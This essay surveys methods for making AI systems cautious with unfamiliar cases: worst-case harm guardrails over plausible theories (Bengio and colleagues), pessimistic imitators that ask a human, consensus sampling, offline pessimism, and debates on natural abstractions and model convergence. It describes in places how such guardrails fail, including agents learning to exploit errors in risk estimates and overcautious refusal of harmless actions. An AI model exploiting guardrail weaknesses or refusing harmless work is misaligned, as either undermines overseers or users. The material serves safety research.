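*AntBO* (2022) limits how far each candidate can be from the best design found so far, and also requires every candidate to meet fixed biophysical rules. In computer tests, it took about 38 steps to find an antibody that bound its target better than a very strong one from a database of 6.9 million. But because the reference point moves, the limit applies to each step and not to the whole search, so small departures can add up to a large one, as with Taylor's burritos. *AntBO* redesigns only one short loop of the antibody, but after several improvements every position in that loop could differ from the original.

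Another approach limits a model's uncertainty about a design. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) shows how designers can choose settings that balance high predicted quality against low uncertainty. Its method corrects for the trained model's influence on which proteins the designers test.

Several DNA sequences can encode the same protein. *Predictor-Guided Latent Space Codon Optimization for Maximizing Protein Expression* (2026) searches for those that make cells produce the most of it, and accounts for uncertainty by avoiding sequences on which its predictors disagree. For nine antibodies, its designs had the highest predicted output of all the methods compared. The model that guided the search was also less uncertain about these designs than about those of the other optimisers.

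Two other models, not used in the search, also predicted the highest output for these designs, but their predictions for them were about as uncertain as those for the competing high-output designs. The designs were therefore familiar mainly by the measure of the model that guided the search. The comparison used predictions rather than laboratory results, so it doesn't show how often the designs fail. *Modeling Protein Evolution with Generative Models* (2026) argues that statistical similarity to natural proteins is a useful proxy, but that the decisive test is whether proteins unlike those in the training data work.

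## Weighing novelty by what is at stake

A limit on novelty treats all unfamiliar features alike. Suppose one natural burrito in a million has a purple tortilla, and one in a million contains a certain wild mushroom. Each feature uses 20 bits, but a mistake about the tortilla spoils a lunch, while a mistake about the mushroom may kill someone. A system that weighed novelty by what is at stake would extend its boundary freely where mistakes do little harm, and hold it back wherever some plausible interpretation of its data predicts disaster.

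A fixed cost ratio can't do this because it weights every wrong acceptance equally. Here the system has to estimate the harm separately for each instance, but its hypotheses don't have to agree on everything. If they differ on whether something in a purple tortilla is a burrito but all predict that eating it is safe, the robot risks little by serving it.

### The average and the worst case

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the choice with a committee. Its members are equally wise, each has a theory that fits the data, and one of them is right, though nobody knows which. If they average their estimates of how likely an action is to do harm, the other members can pull the average below the right estimate. If they use the highest estimate instead, they can't underestimate the risk, because the right estimate is one of theirs.

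Among enough theories, however, there is always a far-fetched one in which a given action ends in disaster. Bengio and colleagues therefore take the worst case only over a *plausible set*. They rank the theories by posterior, from w₁ downwards, and keep the nth theory if

w_n ≥ α(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n).

The designers choose α between 0 and 1. The set always includes the most probable theory. It never holds more than 1/α theories, because the nth most probable theory can have at most 1/n of the combined probability of the top n.

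Suppose the robot has three theories about the mushroom and may serve it only if the probability of harm is at most 0.03.

| Theory | Posterior | Share of the total down to it | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.90 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Makes some people ill | 0.08 | 0.082 | 0.05 |
| Poisonous | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.023, so a robot that averages will serve the mushroom. The worst-case estimate depends on α. At α = 0.1, only the first theory is plausible, and the robot serves the mushroom. At α = 0.05, the second theory is also plausible and raises the estimate to 0.05, which is over the limit, so the robot refuses. At α = 0.01, all three theories are plausible, the estimate is 0.9, and the robot refuses.

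The worst case can be less cautious than the average. At α = 0.1, the worst-case estimate of harm is 0.001, far below the average, because the set excludes the theory that contributes most of the average. Once a theory is in the set, its probability no longer affects the estimate. The robot at α = 0.01 would give the same estimate of 0.9 if "poisonous" had a posterior of 80 per cent.

In the number game, lowering α has the same effect as raising the penalty for a wrong acceptance. Consider a learner that has seen four random draws from 1 to 100 and accepts only numbers that every plausible rule accepts. It accepts all odd numbers at α = 0.5, the odd numbers from 3 to 19 at 0.1, only the primes from 3 to 19 at 0.01, and no new numbers at 0.001.

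### A bound on harm and its price

Suppose the true theory is on the system's list with prior probability p. Unlucky data can lower its posterior for a while, but Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of its ever falling below δp is at most δ. The proof uses the fact that 1 divided by this posterior never rises on average as data arrive. They compare this quantity to the price of a stock. If the price had more than a δ chance of growing by a factor of 1/δ, an investor could buy the stock, wait for that rise, and expect a profit, which is impossible if the price doesn't rise on average.

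If α is smaller than δp, the true theory then never leaves the plausible set. So with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max P(harm | theory),

where the maximum runs over the plausible set. If the three mushroom theories started with equal priors, the true one stays in the set with a probability of at least 70 per cent at α = 0.1, 85 per cent at 0.05 and 97 per cent at 0.01. The data don't have to be independent, so the bound still holds when the system's own actions change what it sees.

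For independent data, a simpler rule uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm. For the mushroom, that theory is "poisonous", at 0.02 × 0.9, so the robot refuses. The rule is safe only after enough observations, and the proof doesn't determine how many are needed.

The bound assumes exact posteriors and a true theory with some prior weight, and meeting it makes the robot less useful when that weight is small. Suppose the true theory takes 50 bits to state, like the invented clause "nothing poisonous in it". Under a simplicity prior, a 99 per cent guarantee then needs an α below about 10⁻¹⁷. A rival theory might agree with the true one except in predicting that the first purple tortilla will be lethal. Nobody has yet served a purple tortilla, so no observation distinguishes the two theories. If the exception takes 20 bits to state, the rival keeps about a millionth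 of the true theory's weight, which is far above α. The robot therefore refuses the purple tortilla as well as the mushroom, and it will refuse almost any novelty for which someone could state a disaster in 56 bits or fewer.

The first open problem that Bengio and colleagues list is "overcautiousness", in which simple theories can fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still rate harmless actions as harmful. They ask, "Can we bound how much this harm-avoidance hampers the agent?" and suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. For example, if the mentor serves a purple tortilla and nobody dies, the theory that predicted a death is ruled out.

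*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that when actions are computer programs, no algorithm can block every dangerous one without also blocking some harmless ones. A guardrail that blocks some harmless programs can still catch every dangerous one, but a finite blacklist will always miss some.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail on a *bandit*, a standard problem named after slot machines. The agent can pull one of ten arms at each of up to 25 steps. Each arm is described by ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. The agent's theories are the 1,024 possible lists. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set the threshold near the average reward of a typical best arm, so the arms with the highest average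 rewards are also the most dangerous.

The guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated chance of exploding is above a limit, and if it forbids all ten, the episode ends. Over 10,000 episodes per setting, the guardrail rejected nearly every action when α was small, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes with more reward and fewer deaths and sometimes the reverse.

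The test favoured averaging, though, because the researchers drew the hidden list at random from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. This makes the average correct over many episodes. The worst-case bound also covers cases where the prior gives the truth too little weight, but the experiment included none.

The useful settings of α also came without a guarantee. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires an α of about 0.00005, and above 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. At larger values of α, the worst case still overestimated the harm much more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for fairly safe arms. For arms with a true 50 per cent chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

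Even a guardrail that knew the hidden list often let the agent die when the limit was 10 per cent, because the limit applies to each step. Over 25 steps, a 10 per cent risk per step gives a 93 per cent chance of death. At the mushroom limit of 3 per cent, the chance would be 53 per cent. To keep the risk over a whole episode to 1 per cent, the limit per step has to be about 0.04 per cent.

### An imitator that asks

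A system can also imitate a trusted person using worst-case estimates of what that person would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a *pessimistic imitator*, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. When the models differ, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to act instead.

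| | Beans | Rice | Mushroom | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 0% | |
| Model C | 60% | 20% | 20% | |
| Imitator | 50% | 20% | 0% | 30% |

An ordinary imitator averages the models, so it would sometimes add the mushroom because of model C. The pessimistic imitator never adds it without asking the cook, because under two plausible models the cook wouldn't add it. If model A is true, the totals including the cook's own answers are 71 per cent beans and 29 per cent rice, close to what the cook would have done alone.

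The true model stays in the plausible set with probability at least 1 − α/p, where p is again the true model's prior. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action of its own more probability than the person would, so it never does anything the person would never do.

Cohen and colleagues wanted this property for their KL budgets because an agent can exploit the small probabilities that an ordinary imitator assigns to things the person would never do. They proved that a budget measured from the pessimistic imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the person. In their words, the principle changes from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". Sometimes no course of action may fit the budget, so the agent has to be able to stop and ask. Staying close to a person's behavior also limits how far the agent can surpass that person.

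Requests fade with time. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t, and there are A possible actions, the expected value of θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + … over an endless run is at most

Aα⁻³(24/p + 12).

The probability can't stay at 1 per cent forever, because the sum of its cubes would then be infinite. It could fall as 1/√t, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps, and the requests would never stop. Increasing caution by making α ten times smaller raises the limit a thousandfold.

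In practice, an imitator can ask for help far less often than the theorem allows. In a toy example, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had the imitator stand in for a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Each choice has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client quits when the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with 531,441 models of the agent and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, compared with the theorem's limit of about 10⁵⁰, and no client quit. Only three-eighths of the steps called for a restaurant, so it asked about 4 per cent of the times it had to choose one.

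Another theorem shows that if an event is unlikely when the person acts, it is also unlikely when the imitator acts, provided the world reacts the same way to both. The theorem's limit on the event's probability has the same large constants, so in the travel agency it is above 1 for any event with a realistic probability.

No practical version of the imitator exists. The person's exact policy has to be among the models, and designers have to guess that policy's prior to set α. Cohen and colleagues thought a collection of separately trained networks might approximate the plausible set. They were reluctant to rely on such a collection where a catastrophe is possible, unless there was a strong argument that it covered every relevant possibility.

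Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, built a related method that can be run. It draws an output from one of several models and is likely to release it only if enough of the others could have produced it with similar probability. After R failed attempts it abstains. If s of the models are safe, the risk is at most R times the average risk of those s, even if nobody knows which ones they are. In a small test on 30 prompts with three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures, the method released none of the tampered images. It abstained on 37 per cent of the prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four.

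The test was deliberately easy because the two honest sources were the same model. Separately developed language models may share so few likely outputs that the method nearly always abstains, particularly on long answers. The method is more promising for short, tightly constrained answers, such as yes or no.

### Learning from a fixed record

The same kind of caution has a long record in *offline learning*, where a system has to choose actions or designs from a fixed dataset and can't try anything out. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) gives the principle as: "Behave as though the world was plausibly worse than you observed it to be." In practice, the system ranks its options by

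estimated value − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets the strength of the pessimism. Suppose the robot has had 100 deliveries from one farm, with an average quality of 0.6, and a single delivery from another, with a quality of 0.9. If uncertainty is 1 divided by the square root of the number of deliveries, and λ is 0.5, the farms score 0.55 and 0.4, so the robot stays with the first.

Pessimism reduces the data a system needs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic system only needs data that covers one good option. Otherwise the data has to cover every option well, since any poorly covered one might look best by luck. However, a pessimistic system also avoids thinly covered options that are excellent. Engineers apply the same idea to designs such as molecules. *Conservative quantum offline model-based optimization* (2025) describes *conservative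 objective models*, which learn to predict a design's quality while a penalty lowers the predictions for designs outside the data.

Statistics alone gives little reason to prefer pessimism. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied the choice among a fixed set of options and proved that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules all have essentially the best possible worst-case performance. The pessimist does badly if the second farm is excellent, and the optimist does badly if its one good delivery was a fluke. Xiao and colleagues could justify pessimism only with a criterion that accounts for how hard it is to estimate the best option's value. Unequal stakes would also justify it. If a bad delivery can poison someone, the optimist's mistake is much worse than the pessimist's.

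Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, compared averaging with pessimism directly. Their simplest test has two arms, and the data cover only one, which gives a reward half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent stays with that arm forever. An agent that maximises its average reward over plausible models tries the other arm briefly and keeps whichever is better. The agent loses a little if the unknown arm is worse and gains a lot if that arm is better. This works because a bad pull does little harm and the agent can switch back, which wouldn't be true of eating a poisonous mushroom.

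They then tested the averaging method on 33 datasets of simulated robot control.

| Data | Datasets | Averaging among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Pessimism was thus most useful where the data showed fairly good behaviour but little variety. Staying close to the data helped less when they showed mostly poor behaviour. On 12 walking and hopping tasks, adding a small uncertainty penalty to the averaging method barely changed the mean score, which was 80.1 with no penalty and 80.4 with a weight of 0.2. A weight of 5 lowered it to 57.4. The effect on individual tasks varied far more, and on one a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues, like most researchers in this field, tuned some settings by testing in the real environment, which designers can't do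 when a failed test would be a disaster.

Pessimism can also stop quality from falling when a search covers many candidate responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit how far the selected responses as a whole can move from the original model, and prove that quality then doesn't fall as the number of candidates grows. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative, because it penalises all unusual responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to score them wrongly. They instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses. They lower a response's score when the network predicts poorly, because the response is then probably unfamiliar to the reward model.

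On a set of school mathematics problems, with 512 candidate answers per problem, the chosen answer was correct as follows.

| Weight on familiarity | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (reward model only) | 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% |
| 1 (familiarity only) | 79.8% |

Choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked almost as well as the best mixture. On harder and quite different problems, choosing by familiarity alone gave the correct answer 22.1 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for a mixture and 1.7 per cent for the reward model alone. The right weight therefore depends on how far one can trust the reward model. Yu and colleagues could find that weight by trial because wrong answers to maths problems do no harm.

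For some problems, no weighting of novelty works. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) identifies cases in which the best designs are so far from the existing data that using the data to choose a design is fundamentally unreliable. It suggests that in high-risk settings a system might do better to abstain.

### When the system misjudges the stakes

All these methods depend on the system recognizing what is at stake, and it learns about harm from examples, just as it learned about burritos. If no theory on its list connects a compound with illness, every plausible theory rates the compound as safe, even in the worst case. Lowering α doesn't help, because it only admits more theories from the same list.

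A system can often detect that something is unfamiliar if it represents that thing as different from what it has seen. In Ni and colleagues' two-armed test, the learned models disagreed about ten times as much about the untried arm as about the familiar one. A trace of toxin is harder to detect because the system may represent a poisoned burrito and a wholesome one identically, in which case its models will agree about both. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) describes a guardrail that predicts the consequences of an AI agent's actions and steers the agent back from danger. This guardrail has the same weakness because it defines safe states within the agent's own internal representation of the world.

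The records of harm can also be wrong. Suppose the robot learns about harm from reports of illness. "Harm is illness" and "harm is reported illness" fit the data equally well as long as every illness leads to a report. If an illness goes unreported, the wrong theory fits the data better, and it implies that a poisoning nobody reports is harmless.

Here the worst case has an advantage over the average. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the plausible set until the first failure. If interfering with the reports is also a harm under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to interfere, even when it assigns the wrong theory a much higher probability. The guardrail can't prevent a report from going missing by accident.

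A learned estimate of risk will contain errors, and the agent that proposes actions may learn to find them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to remove one source of error, which is that a predictor may bias its answers to bring about some outcome. They propose training the predictor only to explain a fixed dataset, so that the consequences of its predictions never affect its training. A guardrail then withholds any output that would multiply the predicted odds of harm by more than a set factor, compared with abstaining. With a factor of ten, the guardrail would let a risk rise from one in a million to one in 100,000, or from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

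They prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof measures harm by what one could reasonably expect from the available data. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data, or harms that need only one wrong answer. If nothing in the data suggests that a new compound is poisonous, the predictor can rate it as safe, and the robot will serve it.

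## Whether a principled balance point exists

In *Conservative concept*, Yudkowsky asked for a rule that is narrow but "simple-ish". A system can't maximise both narrowness and simplicity, so it needs a way to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The balance would be principled if the examples and the system's purpose determined it, so that two competent designers with the same examples and purpose would have to draw the same boundary. So far, every method has also needed some other input to set the balance.

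| Method | What it settles | What designers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest total description | how much each example narrows the rule | a description language and a range of instances |
| Lowest expected cost | when to accept, reject or ask | the cost of each mistake and trustworthy probabilities |
| Fixed error limit or coverage | where the threshold goes on familiar cases | the limit |
| Worst case over plausible theories | how dangerous a new thing might be | α and a prior that includes the true theory |
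| Limited novelty | the most useful choice within the budget | a measure of similarity and the budget |

The purpose can settle some of these inputs. How bad a poisoning is depends on who will eat the burritos, which affects what error rate people will tolerate. But neither the purpose nor the examples determine a description language or a measure of similarity.

### When designers agree on the inputs

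Decision theory offers the best case for a principled answer. If designers agree on a posterior and on the value of every outcome, the system should choose the action a with the highest

Σ P(h | data) × U(a, h),

where U(a, h) is the value of action a if rule h is true, and the sum runs over all the rules. This leaves nothing to taste. Suppose two designers both think a burrito is 99.5 per cent likely to be good, but only one would serve it. They may seem to differ in temperament, but the formula locates their disagreement in the stakes. One may think a poisoning is 100 times as bad as a good burrito is good, while the other thinks it is 1,000 times as bad.

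Taylor and colleagues described the same situation for a system that has to learn its goal. Designers must specify what a state of the world consists of, a prior over the goals the system might have, and how its observations relate to those goals. These three inputs determine the ideal agent, including how much it should explore to find out what people want. But Taylor and colleagues thought specifying them still needed significant research.

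They also explain why a posterior is hard to get right. A Bayesian tank classifier would automatically be uncertain about a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, but only if it had a variable for how much brightness matters. They think finding the right variables is quite difficult in practice.

### Two notations, two boundaries

How a learner classifies cases far from its training examples depends mostly on its prior, and a simplicity prior depends on the language used to express the rules.

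In the number game, for example, "all odd numbers" and "all prime numbers" both fit the seven answers. In ordinary notation, a number is odd if its last digit is odd, while primes take longer to describe. If each number is instead written as a list of its prime factors, so that 12 becomes 2, 2, 3, then a prime is a list with one entry and an odd number is a list without a 2. The rule for odd numbers is now longer because it has to name the 2. Suppose the longer rule takes five extra bits in each notation.

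| Notation | Shorter rule | Odds in its favour | Probability that 9 belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | odd | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| Lists of factors | prime | 32 to 1 | 3% |

The answers are the same and neither notation is contrived, but with a threshold of 90 per cent, the learner accepts 9 in one notation and rejects it in the other. The designers could settle this by asking about 9, but they can't ask about cases they don't know exist, such as an unfamiliar poison.

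A standard theorem limits how much the language can matter. Suppose languages A and B can each state every rule that a computer can follow. Putting a translator in front of a description in one language turns it into a description in the other, so

|K_A(h) − K_B(h)| ≤ c,

where K_A(h) and K_B(h) are the lengths of rule h in the two languages and c is the length of the longer translator. The constant c is the same for every rule, however complicated.

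Over a long run of ordinary cases, the choice of language matters little. If c is 100 bits, changing the language raises the limit on the ideal grammar learner's ungrammatical guesses by at most 144. But the same change can shift the odds between two rules by a factor of about 10^30, and a single wrong guess about a poison can kill someone. Choosing the simplest language doesn't solve this, because a language's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

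### Green, grue and when to generalise

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem famous with an invented colour, *grue*. Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain time t, or if it is blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after t will be blue. "Grue" looks contrived because its English definition has to mention t, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (the same definition with the colours swapped) would have to mention t to define "green". The earlier theory that the first purple tortilla will be lethal has the same form as "all emeralds are grue".

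*Logically Reliable Inductive Inference* (Schulte, 2005) gives an argument for "green" that doesn't depend on vocabulary. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or they switch from green to blue at some point. A learner that predicts green until a blue emerald turns up, and blue from then on, changes its mind at most once. A learner that bets on an early switch may have to change its mind twice. If green emeralds keep coming, it must eventually conclude that all emeralds are green, or it would never be right in a world where they are. A blue emerald may then appear and force the second change.

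Schulte proves that a learner that is sure to reach the truth with at most one change of mind must, after a run of green emeralds, either conclude that all emeralds are green or conclude nothing yet. Speakers of the grue language would count the same changes of mind, so they would have to agree. The argument depends on which sequences of emeralds are possible, and for some other sets of possibilities it favours "grue".

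This standard settles what to generalise but not when. The learner may wait for ten emeralds or ten million, as long as it doesn't wait forever. Schulte also considers learners that try to reach the truth as early as possible. For them, waiting only wastes time, so the best learner declares all emeralds green from the start. Both standards treat every wrong conclusion alike, although a robot's mistake about a mushroom may come to light only after someone dies.

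### Concepts that the world might supply

The choice of language would matter less if some concepts were what philosophers call *natural kinds*, categories such as gold that reflect how the world is organised rather than what people find convenient. If conservative concepts were a natural kind, researchers could discover the right amount of caution instead of choosing it. Taylor and colleagues doubted that they are, but suggested defining a conservative concept as one that contains everything unambiguously positive. What counts as unambiguous would still depend on which rules the learner considers, as it does for the learner that answers only where all its rules agree.

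According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, associated with John Wentworth, capable learners tend to arrive at similar concepts because those concepts are useful for predicting the same world. *The Plan 2025 Update* proposes to build on this by searching an AI's internal concepts for one that would make a good goal.

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one system's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. Suppose a cook fills a day's burritos from one pot of beans. The saltiness of the pot explains why the burritos taste alike, and a taster could work out that saltiness even if one burrito were missing. A variable with both properties is a natural latent, and two systems that predict the burritos equally well should both be able to express it. A trace of toxin in a single burrito can't be detected from the others, so the paper's theorem doesn't guarantee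 that both systems can express it.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes the weaker claim that learning systems may arrive at the same concepts when they face similar pressures in similar environments, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors. On this view, a change in architecture or training may break the agreement. A commenter on the post objected that nobody has established an objectively privileged space in which to group things. Without one, the problem of the two notations remains.

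*An Ontology of Representations Limits of Universality* argues that even real convergence might not make AI systems easier to align. Today's systems learn from measurements and descriptions that people made at a human scale. They may agree because they share these sources, and a system trained on data from other instruments could group things differently.

### How far models agree with each other

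The evidence for convergence has become more qualified. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, the idea that neural networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks have more dimensions in which chance similarities can occur, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, from which researchers often report only the best match.

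To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that one network's representation of a cat might be paired with the other's representation of a bus, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Items still tended to have the same nearest neighbours in both networks, but not at the same distances. A limit on novelty depends on those distances, so a strange burrito could have a real one as its closest relative in both networks, yet be close enough to serve according to only one of them.

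*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured the similarity between language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models were most alike in their early processing of the input and on problems they got wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, untrained networks scored 0.864 for similarity and trained ones 0.612, so training had made them less alike. Gröger and colleagues found that network width inflates measures of this type, which makes the absolute values hard to interpret.

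Similar representations may also stand for different things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal signal responds to both burritos and poisoned imitations, it might mean "burrito" and be wrong about the imitations, or mean "burrito or imitation" and always be right. Finding the same signal in two networks doesn't show which of these it means.

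### How far models agree with people

Language models match people better on broad categories than on fine distinctions within them. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. When words were grouped by the models' internal representations, the groups matched human categories far better than chance. Within a category, the representations correlated only weakly with people's ratings of how typical each item is, below 0.2 for most models. People rate an orange as a typical fruit, for example, and a squash as a borderline one. The study needed access to the models' internals, so it left out the strongest commercial systems.

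Shani and colleagues also scored each set of categories by

bits needed + β × spread within the categories,

which is another formula for balancing simplicity against narrowness. Splitting eight objects into four equal groups instead of two takes one more bit, so it is worth doing only if it reduces the spread by more than 1/β. Somebody has to choose β. By this score, people's categories are less efficient than the models', and Shani and colleagues suggest that the apparent waste may make human concepts more flexible. If so, a learner that found the shortest description would miss the human boundary because it had optimised the wrong thing.

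The finest distinctions may have no single human boundary for a model to match. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models can tell which sense of a word a sentence uses. With broad senses, such as a river bank and a bank for money, the best models disagreed with experts about as much as the experts disagreed with each other. With the finer senses of a large dictionary, agreement was 0.551 between models and experts and 0.600 between experts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

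*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one model can recover another's concept from examples. The first model labels texts, for instance by whether a joke ends with a surprise. The second reads the labelled texts and writes a rule to explain them. The first model then applies this rule to new texts, and the researchers check whether the labels match those from the original concept.

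Of 1,270 concepts, 321 already transferred well, and 884 transferred better as models became more capable, with no sign of levelling off. The other 65 stopped improving before they transferred well. Many of these depend on identity or social groups, such as a comedian's voice. Increasing the number of examples from 30 to 90 didn't help, and GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than the 14 models in the main experiment, also fell short on all 65. Earlier studies had measured human agreement on 37 of them, and people agreed at least moderately on 76 per cent of those. Spangher and colleagues note that transfer works because both models draw on the same restricted set of rules. The successes therefore show that the models share a set of likely concepts, which may differ from the set people use.

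### Cases chosen to divide the models

Models that agree on ordinary cases can still disagree at the boundary. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared six models' predictions of which faces look alike. The predictions were hard to tell apart on random faces, but each model's predictions formed a distinct cluster when the researchers selected faces to make the models disagree.

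In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) did something similar with four image classifiers trained to withstand small malicious changes to a picture. Earlier research had suggested that such training brings classifiers closer to human vision. For each pair of classifiers, they adjusted the input to an image generator until one classifier labeled the resulting picture, say, a lion and the other labeled it a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a share of the 1,008 pictures.

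Each of the four classifiers matched people's answers between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time on pictures made so that it and another classifier would give opposite answers. The average had to be about 50 per cent, because each person must agree with exactly one of the two classifiers. The figures therefore show only that none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the others.

Better evidence comes from 17 other classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They matched people's choices 67.3 per cent of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the classifiers' agreement with people exceeded chance by a little over half as much as people's agreement with each other. People drew a fairly consistent boundary, and the classifiers had learned only part of it.

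Writing the purpose down reduces such disagreement but doesn't remove it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that set one value against another, such as a request for a thrilling story about teenage shoplifters that has no moral. Twelve leading models of the time differed substantially on more than 70,000 of them. Three models, each given the full text of OpenAI's published rules for its models, then judged whether responses complied. Any two agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, and they often disagreed because they interpreted the same wording differently. The requests were deliberately hard, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

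### Extending a concept to new situations

Armstrong doesn't expect every concept to have one correct extension. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview with Daniel Filan, he says that discoveries can separate the features a concept relies on. Sometimes the old concept has one clear successor, as energy did after relativity. Temperature has two, the physical quantity and the feeling of hot and cold. Armstrong wants a system to notice when a concept's features separate, list the possible successors and choose sensibly among them.

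New data can help with the list even without labels. In one of his examples, each picture shows a digit above a copy of itself. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but any curve in either digit could also be used to sort the pictures. If the system then sees pictures with a 0 above a 1, it learns that the upper and lower digits can differ and that it should treat them as separate features. This supplies some of the variables that Taylor and colleagues found hard to choose, but only for features that vary separately somewhere in the data.

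When several heirs remain, Armstrong suggests being conservative across them, for instance by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one plan scores 100 under one interpretation of a goal and 0.01 under another, while a second plan scores 10 under both. The first plan has the higher total, but the second has the higher sum of logarithms (2 versus 0 in base 10). The ranking also doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of each interpretation's scores, because multiplying every score under one interpretation by 1,000 adds the same amount to each plan's sum. Designers still have to decide which interpretations to include.

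Filan pressed this point with a modern version of grue. Suppose one interpretation is that Filan wants a high bank balance, and another is that he wants a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. From then on the two are opposites, so no compromise satisfies both. Armstrong would ignore such interpretations unless something in a person's behaviour hinted at the reversal. He acknowledged that people judge for themselves which changes are relevant, and that whether a concept extends "well" is a value judgement. He therefore hopes for a family of acceptable extensions rather than a single right one, and thinks that how hard they are to find is more a question for experiments than for theory.

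### The disadvantage of caution

Christiano would leave the balance to learning wherever a good judge can provide the reward. He argued that which parts of the problem learning can solve is an empirical question, and that hand-built solutions have a poor record compared with learned ones. Yudkowsky worried that no test would settle the question in time, because Christiano could expect more predictive power to fix a simple system that failed, while Yudkowsky could object that a system that succeeded had been tested on cases too similar to its training cases.

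Christiano also noted that a conservative agent is at a significant disadvantage against one that isn't. With the test scores used earlier, a kitchen that accepts at most 1 per cent of bad burritos accepts only 37 per cent of good ones. A rival that accepts up to 5 per cent of bad burritos accepts 64 per cent of good ones, so it can sell about 70 per cent more good burritos from the same supply. If customers can't tell which kitchen is safer, the cautious one may go out of business.

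Competition also affects the harm assigned to a poisoning, the one input that was supposed to follow from the purpose. Suppose a poisoning does 100 units of harm, but the kitchen bears only 10 of them, and each good burrito brings a gain of 1. With the same formula and probabilities, minimising expected loss gives a threshold of 91 per cent if only the kitchen's share of the harm is counted, and 99 per cent if all of it is. A limit on every kitchen would remove the careless one's advantage, but the kitchens and their customers would have different reasons for choosing its level.
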